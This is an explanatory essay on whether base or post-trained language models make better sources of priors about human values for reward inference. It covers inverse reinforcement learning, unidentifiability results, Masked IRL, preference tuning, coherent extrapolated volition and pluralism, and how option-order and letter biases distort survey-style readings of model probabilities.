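# Base and post-trained language models as sources of priors about human values

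## Why reward inference needs a prior about human values

Reward inference means working out what a person values from what they do or say. It matters when people want a machine to serve someone's goals but cannot write those goals down as a formula. The best-known family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), searches for a reward function that makes sense of a person's recorded actions. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation or action. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) relate IRL to the economist's notion of revealed preference and note that what IRL has to get right depends on its use. A wrong guess about a person's motives is acceptable to an engineer who only wants a robot to copy that person's skill, provided the copying works, but not to someone who wants to know what the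 person values.

Inferring what a person wants requires prior assumptions about what people tend to value. Large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text, have become one source of these assumptions. The assumptions can come from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, or from a post-trained model, which is the same model after further training on instructions, preferences or other rewards. The two often give different pictures of human values.

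### Bayes' rule and the case of Mara

The standard way to write the inference is Bayes' rule:

P(values | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | values) × P(values)

The last term is the value prior, the probability a system assigns to each account of what a person values before it takes that person's behaviour into account. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour if a given account were true. Multiplying the two for each account, then dividing by the total so that the results add up to 1, gives the posterior, the probability of each account given the observed behaviour.

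The likelihood requires a theory of how people turn values into actions. Most work assumes noisy (or "Boltzmann") rationality, meaning that a person picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β × R), where R is the action's reward and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person approaches always taking the best action. Researchers make this assumption more for convenience than because it has been shown to be true. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out that near-optimal choice poorly describes anyone still learning what they like, such as a film-watcher who tries several genres before settling on thrillers.

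Suppose an imaginary person, Mara, turns down a better job in another city. Either she cares most about her parents, who live nearby, or she cares most about her own ease and dislikes upheaval. Suppose also that the value prior gives 0.6 to care for her parents and 0.4 to ease, and that a person with either priority would refuse such an offer nine times in ten. (All figures about Mara are invented.) Multiplying each prior probability by 0.9 gives 0.54 and 0.36, and dividing by their sum, 0.90, gives 0.6 and 0.4 again. Because the refusal is equally likely under either motive, the system's estimate of Mara's motives still comes entirely from the prior.

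Watching Mara for longer is often the right response. Suppose she later accepts a demanding job ten minutes from her parents' house, and that someone who puts her parents first is three times as likely to do this as someone who puts her own ease first. The odds that Mara puts her parents first rise from 1.5 to 4.5, and the probability from 0.6 to about 0.82. With enough evidence of this sort, the prior matters little. But the update depends on the assumption that Mara's choices tend to serve what she values, and we can't check that assumption however long we watch her.

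### Planners, rewards and the limits of observation

Even a perfectly rational person's choices don't fully reveal their rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares how economists and machine-learning researchers infer rewards from choices, shows that the same choice probabilities can generally come from more than one combination of rewards, beliefs and patience. The analyst therefore has to fix something in advance, for example by assuming that the person's beliefs match the real probabilities and setting the reward for one action in every state. With S states and A actions, that leaves S × (A − 1) unknown rewards, exactly as many as there are free choice probabilities. Mara's decision has one state and two actions, so her behaviour reveals only one number, the difference in value between staying and going, and not the reason for that difference.

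For a person who always acts optimally, observation across enough different environments can in principle reduce such gaps to harmless differences of scale. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified a gap that remains however many environments one observes. They model a person as a reward function R, which encodes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behavior and includes all the person's biases and limits. Applying p to R gives the policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation, so p(R) = π. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows π perfectly and has nothing more to learn from watching. The observer must then determine which planner and reward produced the policy.

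Unfortunately, any reward function will do. For every R there is some planner that turns it into π, if only the planner that ignores its input. Several pairs need almost nothing beyond the policy itself:

- An indifferent planner, which produces π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere. The person wants nothing and merely behaves.
- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. The person wants exactly what they do and never makes a mistake.
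- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the greedy planner's reward function multiplied by minus one.

A sensible pair (p, R) also has an anti-rational twin, (−p, −R). The planner −p does with any reward what p would do with its negative, so −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π. Every choice Mara will ever make fits both the pair in which she loves her parents and plans competently, and its twin, in which she wishes them ill and plans so perversely that she ends up looking after them.

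Regret is the reward an assistant forgoes by not following the best policy. Using a theorem from earlier work on corrupted reward signals, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, without assumptions about the planner, any policy the assistant adopts has at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function that the observer cannot rule out.

Scientists usually break ties of this kind with Occam's razor, so the paper tests it. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Getting from (p, R) to (−p, −R) takes two minus signs, so the two pairs have nearly the same complexity in any reasonable programming language. The degenerate pairs in the list have close to the lowest complexity of any pair that generates π, because a short routine converts any such pair into one of them.

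The sign flip and the simplicity of the degenerate pairs rest on short proofs, which hold for languages that can express operations such as negation in few symbols. (One could rig a language in which the right answer is the shortest, as the paper acknowledges.) The paper only conjectures that the decomposition people would call reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, and the case for this is qualitative. A reasonable account must specify human biases in fine detail, such as why irrelevant digits sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Judgements of rationality also vary between cultures and even within one person, and nobody has yet found a simple recipe for such an account. A critic can fairly reply that the true workings of Mara's mind might be intricate and still be the shortest way to generate her behaviour. That would weaken the argument from degenerate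 pairs. It would do much less to weaken the argument from the sign-flipped twin, because the account in which Mara loves her parents and the one in which she hates them would still differ in length by only a couple of symbols.

Opposite values can also produce the same act without any perversity, which matters if the twin seems too contrived to worry about. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. She makes the same call in both cases, even though the two rewards are exact negatives of each other.

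The observer lacks a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what counts as a person's values that observing behaviour alone cannot supply. Some normative assumptions are easy to make. For example, assuming that people are closer to rational than to anti-rational rules out the twin. It is harder to settle whether Mara's dislike of upheaval reflects something she values avoiding, which belongs in R, or a bias that keeps her from a life she would prefer, which belongs in p. People make such judgements about one another all the time and often agree. Since the theorem also applies to human observers, the paper concludes that they must share priors they did not get from observation.

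Reward inference therefore has to build in an assumption, and a wrong one can badly distort the result. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews theoretical results in which even tiny errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The paper proposes skipping that model and training a system on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. This works well on simulated robot tasks, where an experimenter can set the reward and record the resulting behaviour, but nobody has a comparable dataset of human decisions, such as career choices, labelled with their true motives.

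### Masked IRL: a language model supplies the assumption

Ordinary text is perhaps the nearest substitute. People write constantly about why they and others did things, and a model that learns to predict such writing picks up regularities about motives. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a general way to elicit what a pretrained model has learned, which is to put candidate answers into a sentence template and combine the probabilities the model assigns to the relevant words into a plausibility score. The paper's example concerns Albert Einstein's awards, but the template could equally begin "Mara turned down the job because" and continue with each account of her motives.

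*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) presents a related working system for a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A user guides the arm along a path and adds a short instruction. The path alone is ambiguous. If it curves near the person and away from the laptop, the user might want the arm to pass near the person, avoid the laptop, or do both, or might just like curved paths. The system describes each moment with nineteen numbers: twelve for the gripper's position and rotation, and seven for the locations of the person, laptop and table. With few demonstrations, a learned reward function tends to depend on numbers unrelated to what the user meant.

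The language model, GPT-4o, identifies which numbers matter. Its prompt describes the scene, lists all nineteen numbers and includes the instruction, for example to stay close to the table surface and keep the cup upright. GPT-4o must explain, for each number, whether the robot needs to attend to it, and then output the mask as a string of ones and zeros. If the instruction is vague ("Stay away"), GPT-5 first compares the user's path with the shortest path between the same two points and proposes a clearer command, such as staying away from the laptop.

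The mask then enters the training objective:

total loss = IRL loss + λ × masking loss

The IRL loss is the negative log-probability of the demonstrated paths, on the assumption that the user is noisily rational. The system computes the masking loss by adding random noise to each number that GPT-4o marked with a zero and penalizing the reward function for any change in its output. It then minimizes the IRL loss plus λ times the masking loss, where the constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. This is equivalent to maximizing the likelihood multiplied by exp(−λ × masking loss), so the penalty acts as the prior, P(values), in Bayes' rule. The penalty favours reward functions that ignore what GPT-4o marked as irrelevant, although GPT-4o never outputs a probability.

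In simulation, a comparison method that also used the instructions but had no mask needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL. On a real arm, with 1,200 demonstrations spread over 50 preferences, Masked IRL cut average regret relative to that method by 59.4% with a perfect mask and by 44.8% with GPT-4o's. The gap roughly measures how much GPT-4o's mistakes hurt performance. With clear instructions, GPT-4o found every relevant number, but about a fifth of the numbers it marked as relevant were irrelevant. With vague instructions, nearly half were irrelevant. The soft penalty tolerated these errors, but a variant that deleted the masked-out numbers altogether did poorly with GPT-4o's masks, as one would expect, since later evidence cannot restore what a prior has ruled out completely.

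Other designs use the language model in other places. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) builds the mask directly into P(values). A simulated car keeps a running estimate of how much the driver cares about each feature of the road, such as distance from traffic cones, and the mask sets how much each estimate can change when the driver nudges the wheel. Estimates for features unrelated to what the driver said stay nearly fixed. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes candidate reward functions as code, so it influences which hypotheses the search considers.

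The robot case is easier than Mara's because the user gave an instruction, the demonstration showed whether the user wanted the mug nearer or farther, and the assumption of noisy rationality had already excluded the anti-rational twin. Mara gave no instruction, so a language model that supplies the prior about her values has to weigh parents against ease using what it has learned about people in general, which depends on how its developers trained it.

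### Why one model family yields two priors

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns from an enormous quantity of text to assign high probability to whatever word, or piece of a word, comes next. The result is called the base model, and its probabilities reflect that text, including any slant in who writes and what they write about.

Post-training usually continues with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers that developers have written or selected. Preference tuning then moves the model toward answers that raters prefer. One version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses comparisons between answers to train a separate reward model, which scores how much people would prefer each answer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out the general scheme, in which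 user feedback trains the reward model and the reward model's scores train the agent. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

Preference tuning is also reward inference, with raters' choices as the behaviour, and here too the behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward. The usual formula assumes noisy rationality again: the further an answer's score exceeds its rival's, the more likely a rater is to choose it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that in general no single reward function fits such comparisons best until the analyst fixes the reward of some reference action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that when raters disagree, the formula also implicitly decides how to combine their preferences, and that DPO inherits this problem. Leike and colleagues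 left the question of whose preferences should count outside their scope. In practice, whoever chooses the raters and the examples answers it, and those choices affect any prior taken from the post-trained model.

So the two versions can disagree about Mara despite having the same architecture and pretraining text. Suppose the base model, based on how people write about refused job offers, assigns a probability of 0.6 to her having refused in order to care for her parents. Suppose the post-trained model assigns 0.9, because raters liked answers that interpreted other people's conduct generously. Her refusal fits both motives equally well, so the posteriors are also 0.6 and 0.9. An assistant using 0.9 might reasonably search only for jobs near her parents, while one using 0.6 would do better to ask her why she refused.

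## Deciding what the prior should represent

Whether 0.6 or 0.9 is the better prior for Mara depends on what the number is a probability of. "What Mara values" could mean the values that are common among people in her position, the values that actually move her, or the values she would stand by after thinking it over. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, similarly distinguishes between doing what a person instructs, what they intend, what their behaviour reveals they prefer, and what they would prefer if rational and informed. Choosing a method often determines which meaning is used without anyone noticing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that inverse reinforcement learning aims at revealed preferences, while methods that try to remove cognitive biases aim at informed ones.

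### Three questions about Mara

Suppose the system doesn't yet know that Mara refused the job, since the likelihood brings that in later. It could put any of these questions to a language model:

- **Population:** Among people who get a better job offer in another city, what share care most about their parents, and what share about their own ease?
- **Individual:** Mara is an only child and her parents are in their eighties. How likely is it that she cares most about them?
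- **Reflection:** If Mara knew how the move would turn out and had time to think, which of the two would she want to guide her?

The population and individual questions concern the same quantity at different levels of detail. A population share is the average of the individual probabilities, so 0.6 can be right for the whole group of people with such an offer while 0.8 is right for those in the group who are an only child with elderly parents. The population share is the best available prior for a complete stranger, but once the system knows something about Mara, it should use that information.

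The reflection question concerns a different quantity, because Mara may care most about her ease and wish she didn't. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) illustrates this with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's term, is B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people but in fact because Fred hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at what he had wanted if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, because we may want things we don't want to want. Similarly, 40% of people might put their ease first while only 10% would do so on reflection, and both figures would be correct.

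Another choice is how much reflection to allow. Yudkowsky calls an extrapolation short-distance if the person would readily agree once someone explained it, and long-distance if they would find it incomprehensible. He thinks a human helper should stop where a friend would stop agreeing, because people extrapolate one another unreliably and are too inclined to interfere in others' lives "for their own good". The superintelligence he proposes would go much further, acting on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, wherever those wishes agree. The short-distance version is more usable for an assistant that helps Mara look for work, partly because the assistant can test it by explaining its reasoning and asking her.

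### Matching the targets to three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define three ways a model can represent a variety of values. Their definitions describe a model's answers to users rather than priors, but they help make the three targets more exact.

A model is *distributionally pluralistic* with respect to a population if it is as likely to give each response as that population is. This definition is almost identical to the population target, and it requires the user to name the population. Mara's population could be all adults, her compatriots, or people whose skills attract offers from other cities, and the share who put their parents first may differ between these groups. A model that meets the definition will also repeat common opinions often, even harmful ones, which Sorensen and colleagues list as a limitation. This is less of a defect in a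 prior, because a system that infers motives should expect spite if spite motivates many people.

A model is *steerably pluralistic* if, given a question and an attribute such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a particular value, it produces a response that faithfully reflects the attribute. This partly suits the individual target, with a description of Mara as the attribute. However, Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes can reduce people to stereotypes. A good prior also stays uncertain about whatever the description doesn't settle. A model that turned "only child of elderly parents" into a probability of 0.99 would have followed its instructions but been too confident to provide a good prior for Mara.

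*Overton pluralism* takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Designers may add restrictions, for instance for safety. Overton pluralism comes nearest to the reflection target because it holds answers to a standard instead of only counting them. It still falls short, since what the public finds reasonable may not be what Mara would endorse, and the definition yields a set of answers without weights. A system could use this set to decide which accounts of Mara it shouldn't rule out, but it would need another source for the weights.

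Sorensen and colleagues doubt that one model can always satisfy all three definitions, and note that Overton and distributional pluralism may conflict. So it makes little sense to ask which version of a model is more pluralistic, or has the better prior, before choosing a target.

### The case for the base model

The main argument for the base model comes from its training objective. In pretraining, the model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that 60% of texts continue a passage like Mara's with her parents and 40% with her ease. A model that gives "parents" the probability q then has an average loss of

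−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The expected loss is smallest at q = 0.6, where it is about 0.67. At q = 0.9 it is about 0.98, so training penalizes the model for being more confident than the text warrants. Sorensen and colleagues argue in general terms from this property that pretraining may teach a model the spread of opinion in a population, and they suspect that the usual post-training methods reduce that spread.

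The mathematics of preference tuning shows why it might. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for the model that this kind of tuning approximates:

tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β sets how strongly tuning shifts the model toward high-reward answers. Suppose raters like generous interpretations enough that exp(β × reward) is six times as large for "parents" as for "ease". The odds of "parents" over "ease" then rise from 1.5 to 9, and the probability of "parents" rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, but with the raters' preferences among answers in place of evidence about Mara.

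A related argument is that a base model keeps motives that people have but don't approve of, because no small group of raters has decided which motives it may attribute to people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a story continued by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and in the model's continuation he writes a lukewarm reference to protect his own chances. Anyone trying to infer David's motives needs that possibility in the prior. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) argues more generally that tuning moves a model's predictions from behaviour people exhibit, such as bluffing and retaliation, toward behaviour they endorse.

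The argument from the training objective shows only that the model learns frequencies in text. Sorensen and colleagues limit their hypothesis to "the population of internet users", and even for that population, inferring how many people hold a view from how often it appears in text requires that everyone write equally often. If 60% of people stay for their parents and 40% stay for comfort, but the first group writes about it twice as often, that group produces 75% of the text, and a perfectly trained base model would learn 75%.

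Their small experiment suggests that the gap between text and people is wide, although they present it mainly as evidence about tuning. They compared base and post-trained versions of several models with people's answers to international surveys, using Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. For American answers, the base version of Google's Gemma 7B scored 0.36 and the post-trained version 0.52, and the base models were also closer in the other survey comparisons. But every base model was further from both the American and Japanese publics (at least 0.33) than the two publics were from each other (0.26). Part of the base models' distance from people is probably noise, since base models can answer multiple-choice questions erratically.

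Base models also differ from one another. Christian and colleagues posed questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" to Gemma and to Meta's Llama. In small, untuned versions of both, Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma did and words about relationships lower. At most one of them can match a given population. Somebody chose each model's training text, so the claim that no small group has filtered a base model is true only of groups of raters.

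Fiction is part of that text. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two versions of BERT, an older language model that learned by filling in missing words. One version was trained only on Wikipedia, while the full model also learned from novels. About half of the Wikipedia version's output read like the work of a gentleman scientist preoccupied with state policy, and the rest resembled a database of popular culture. The full model produced a variety of voices. Novels may therefore supply a good deal of what a model learns about people's inner lives, but novelists choose motives partly because they are interesting. They have less use for ordinary ones, such as turning down a job because moving house is a nuisance. Any spam and advertising left in the training text also count as evidence about people.

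The most awkward problem is that a base model predicts a document. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that researchers never test such a model directly, only some entity that it simulates. What people write also depends heavily on their surroundings, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes. In a letter to an employer Mara might cite "family reasons" whatever the truth. The probability the model gives to a motive is thus an average over the documents that the prompt might belong to:

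P(motive | prompt) = Σ P(document type | prompt) × P(motive | document type, prompt)

Suppose the probability of "parents" is 0.8 in novels and 0.4 in advice forums. A prompt that could equally well open either gives 0.6. If rephrasing the prompt makes a forum nine times as likely as a novel, the probability falls to 0.44, although nothing about Mara has changed. A careful user can exploit this by writing prompts that resemble candid accounts from people like her. But pretraining doesn't supply the judgement needed to decide which kinds of document are candid about motives.

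The base model looks weakest on long-distance reflection. A comment in the forum discussion *Alignment* gives the example of blueprints for a fusion power plant. Nobody knows how to build one that works, so any blueprints online are fictional or wrong, and a base model that predicts text well should produce more blueprints like them. Similarly, there is no real record of what Mara would conclude after years of perfectly informed thought. Short-distance reflection is easier because people write a great deal about choices they regretted once they learned more.

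### The case for the post-trained model

A post-trained model's most obvious advantage is that it answers the question. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) explain in *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* that models with only pretraining struggle with the varied tasks users set, and that developers use supervised fine-tuning to address this. Marks and colleagues describe post-training as refining one character, the Assistant, whose lines in a dialogue the model then predicts. This greatly reduces uncertainty about what document the model is continuing. It also lets users say in plain words whether they want a population share, an estimate for Mara or a guess at what she would endorse. The answer is still what the Assistant would say about Mara, though, and a character whose training rewards kindness may be a poor judge of unkind motives.

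The more ambitious claim is that tuning carries judgements that people have endorsed, which would bring the model closer to the reflection target. Gabriel explains why one might want this. People sometimes prefer things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction for example. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. And people who have had few opportunities may learn to want little. Suppose Mara turned down the job because years of bad ones had taught her not to expect anything from a better one. A prior that accurately recorded how often people settle for little might attribute her choice to love of ease. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for reliable value alignment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values,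 norms and reasons, so preferences are informative about those things but are not themselves the right target.

Whether tuning gives a model considered judgements depends on who judged what. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, labelers wrote model answers to about 13,000 instructions and ranked alternative outputs. Yao and colleagues say that models learn generic preferences from such data, for instance for good organization and a friendly style, and they warn of biases and contradictions in the data. A rater who prefers the kinder of two answers about Mara has endorsed that answer, but hasn't claimed that nine people in ten put their parents first or that Mara would want to. Reading the post-trained model's 0.9 as either claim therefore confuses approval of an answer with a belief about people.

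People can at least inspect written principles. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published its "constitution" in January 2026, so readers can see what the company endorsed. The forum post *Constitutional AI Alignment* quotes Anthropic's statement that it uses this document at various stages of training. But the constitution is one company's policy on how Claude should behave, so it is only indirect evidence of what Mara or anyone else values.

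Yudkowsky had in mind endorsement by the person concerned, with better information. Raters and companies can't provide that, and neither can averaging across raters. Sorensen and colleagues observe that RLHF implicitly fits an average preference and treats disagreement as noise, whereas Yudkowsky would let a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Closer approximations may be possible. In 2023, Leike proposed in *Musings on the Alignment Problem* to use language models to build towards coherent extrapolated volition. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely instrumental, and suggests asking people about choices they made using such criteria. An assistant could ask Mara about an earlier choice of that kind and what she was looking for when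 she made it.

A post-trained model still reflects the frequencies of its base model's training text as well as what the raters endorsed, because the base probabilities remain a factor in the tuning formula. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data but built on different base models. When scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

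### The circularity objection

Armstrong and Mindermann also express the need for a normative assumption in probabilities. For a policy π, a reward function R and planners p,

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. The left side has no value until somebody supplies P(p), the prior probability of each planner. They treat this as an instance of David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise.

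Suppose a designer takes the missing premise from a post-trained model. Preference tuning is itself reward inference, and it assumes that raters are noisily rational. The designer has therefore justified an assumption about Mara's planner with a model that rests on an assumption about the raters' planners. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes a related criticism of the field, which assumes that a system can learn human values by observing behaviour but rarely tries to define values.

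The objection also applies to the base model, since writing is behaviour too. But people reveal their shared normative assumptions when they judge one another's motives, and ordinary text is full of such judgements ("she says it was for her parents, but she was frightened"). A base model can reproduce these without any rater's help, which counts in its favour. Someone must still decide to treat them as evidence about values rather than as gossip or flattery, and that decision is itself a normative assumption.

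The circle does little harm when the assumption about raters is much safer than the conclusion about Mara. Hardly anyone believes that raters systematically choose the answers they like least, and a designer who agrees that they don't has little reason to take Mara's anti-rational twin seriously. The circle is dangerous when the raters and Mara share a fault. If people generally prefer flattering explanations of conduct, raters will reward them and Mara will give one of her own conduct. Her agreement with the model will then look like independent confirmation, and collecting more ratings won't expose the error. A designer can reduce the risk by stating the contested assumption openly and using the model only for the details. For example, the designer could state that a dislike of upheaval counts as a bias if Mara says she would gladly be rid of it.

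### Empirical and moral disputes

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate two tasks that evaluations of AI often treat as one. The first is to predict how a given population's moral judgements about a question would be distributed. The second is to reach a judgement and justify it by valid reasoning from the principles of some moral theory. The tasks are independent, because a model can match a survey exactly without justifying any of the answers, and valid reasoning can lead it to a conclusion that most of the population rejects.

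Much of the argument over base and post-trained models is about facts that data could settle. A survey can measure how many people put their parents first, and comparing the two versions of a model can show whether tuning changed its estimate. Even the reflection target is partly empirical. If Mara doesn't know that her parents hope she will take the job, someone can tell her and see whether she changes her mind. Shapira and colleagues claim that tuning favours endorsed behaviour. That claim is also empirical, so a person could accept it and still think an assistant ought to serve the endorsed motives.

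Data can't settle whether an assistant should act on a love of ease that Mara would rather not have, or which population should stand in for her when little is known about her. Data also can't answer Gabriel's question of whether a system that learns values from human conduct should include everyone or leave out people whose conduct is plainly unethical. He concludes that inference from human-generated data can't solve the problem of value alignment by itself, because people can be mistaken about what is right. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls for frameworks that specify how values are structured instead of treating every preference or statement as equally valid. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) emphasizes collective agreement on principles, because without it some people would impose their views on others.

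A designer whose assistant will act for Mara has to address these moral questions, but someone who only wants to forecast whether she will take the next job does not. The designer may also have to consider her parents. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* raises the question of whether only the user's preferences, goals and well-being count.

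## Reading a model's values and separating disagreement from noise

After deciding what the prior should represent, a designer still has to get a number from the model. Suppose the target is the population share, and a base model gives 60% to parents and 40% to ease. People may really be divided that way, and the model may have learned the split from their writing. But it's also possible that the question had no effect on the answer, and the split only reflects which letter labeled each option. A prior should keep real disagreement and leave out noise, but a single reading isn't enough to distinguish them.

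### The reading procedure

The usual method borrows the multiple-choice format of surveys. Researchers read the answer from the probabilities the model gives to its next token (a word or piece of a word), so the model never has to write a reply. For people in Mara's position, the steps are:

1. **Pose the question.** The prompt asks "Which matters more to you in deciding whether to move for a job?", lists "A. Being near my parents" and "B. My own ease", and ends with "Answer:". The model stands in for a randomly chosen respondent, so its probabilities serve as an estimate of how many people would pick each option.
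2. **Take the option-token probabilities.** Suppose the model gives 0.42 to "A" and 0.18 to "B", counting each letter both with and without a space before it.
3. **Check how much probability they hold.** Here the two letters hold 0.60. The other 0.40 belongs to tokens that would begin something else, such as a sentence of explanation.
4. **Renormalize.** Dividing each probability by 0.60 gives 0.70 for parents and 0.30 for ease.
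5. **Average over option orders.** Ask again with ease as option A and parents as option B, then average the two results for each answer. This average is the adjusted response. Two options have only two orders, but six have 720, so researchers sometimes try a sample of the orders.

The check has to come before renormalizing, which hides how little probability went to the options. Probabilities of 0.042 and 0.018 would also give 70/30, although 94% of the model's probability lay elsewhere. There is no agreed cut-off. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied how six base models and their post-trained versions judge texts. The statistical comparisons excluded any condition in which the answer words held less than 30% of the probability. On one task, two Gemma 3 base models reached only 18% and 25%.

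Post-trained models can fail the check too, since they often start with a sentence instead of a letter. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) had to instruct GPT-4 to answer survey questions with a single letter. Without that instruction, the answer letters were usually missing from the five most probable tokens, the only ones OpenAI's interface revealed. For base models, Sorensen and colleagues placed three answered questions before each real one so that the models would continue the pattern with a letter. They averaged the results over five versions of the prompt with randomly chosen example answers, in case the examples pushed the model toward a particular letter.

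Researchers comparing two versions of a model should also give both the same prompt. Post-trained models normally receive questions in a chat format with special markers. If only the post-trained version gets that format, a difference in their answers could come from the training or from the markers.

### A 70% answer with no opinion in it

Suppose the second reading, with ease as option A, again gives 70% to "A". Parents now get 0.30 instead of 0.70, so the adjusted response is 0.50 for both parents and ease. The model favoured the letter A, and its answers show no preference between the two options. Anyone who stopped after the first reading would have put 0.70 for parents into Mara's prior.

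An adjusted response near 50/50 can arise in several ways, so it is worth keeping the separate readings. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Probability of "parents" as option A | Probability of "parents" as option B | Adjusted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the letter | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Indifferent to the letter | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Leans toward parents but follows the letter more | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

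The model that favors neither answer letter may have learned that people are evenly split on the question. It would also produce the same readings if the question had no effect on its answer, and only its answers to other questions could show which explanation is true.

If the letters had no effect, the last model would answer 60/40, or odds of 1.5 for parents. But the letter A multiplies the odds of whatever it labels by nine. The odds for parents are therefore 13.5 in one order (a probability of 0.93) and about 0.17 in the other (0.14), and averaging the two probabilities almost erases the lean towards parents. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, as Laubrock does, would restore 60/40, but exactly so only if the letter changes the odds by the same factor in both orders, which may not be true of a real model. When two readings are this far apart, neither kind of average is very reliable.

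Changing the order of the options in a question can drastically change a model's answers. Laubrock asked the base version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whether short chat messages came from a human or an AI. It answered "AI" for 89% of the messages when the options were in one order and for none when the order was reversed.

### Forty-three models and the US census

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed how much of the early survey research on language models such effects might explain. They put 25 questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models, the largest of which were GPT-3 and GPT-4. This annual US Census Bureau survey covers topics such as sex, health insurance, education and income. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people in the 2019 edition.

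To measure how evenly the answers spread over n options, they used normalized entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

Normalized entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when the options share it equally. A 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.97, and a 92/8 split has an entropy of 0.40. Among Americans, entropy varies greatly with the question: it is close to 1 for a person's sex and much lower for whether the person has given birth in the past year, because most people answer no. The base models' entropy varied far less between questions. Larger models gave more even answers than smaller ones, almost regardless of the question.

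The researchers suspected that the option letters were influencing the models' answers. They defined a model's A-bias as the share of its probability that goes to "A" across all option orders, minus the 1/n that an unbiased model would give to each of n options. The letter-following model in the table above has an A-bias of 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. Every model they tested had a substantial A-bias, which was about as large in tuned models as in base models and strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Reversing the options for sex could make GPT-2 appear to represent a population with far too many women or too few.

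A further experiment supports the explanation that models favour the label "A" because it often begins an English sentence. "I" begins sentences even more often, and small models came to prefer it when the researchers labelled the options "A" and "I". Using labels of roughly equal frequency, such as R, S and N, somewhat weakened the preference for particular letters, but the models then relied more on an option's position in the list. Averaging over option orders is therefore still necessary when the labels are changed.

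After that averaging, the base models' normalized entropy was about 1 on every question, regardless of model size. Most of the apparent differences between the models had come from labels and order. The tuned models' entropy varied more from question to question, but tuning brought answers clearly closer to the census only in the larger models.

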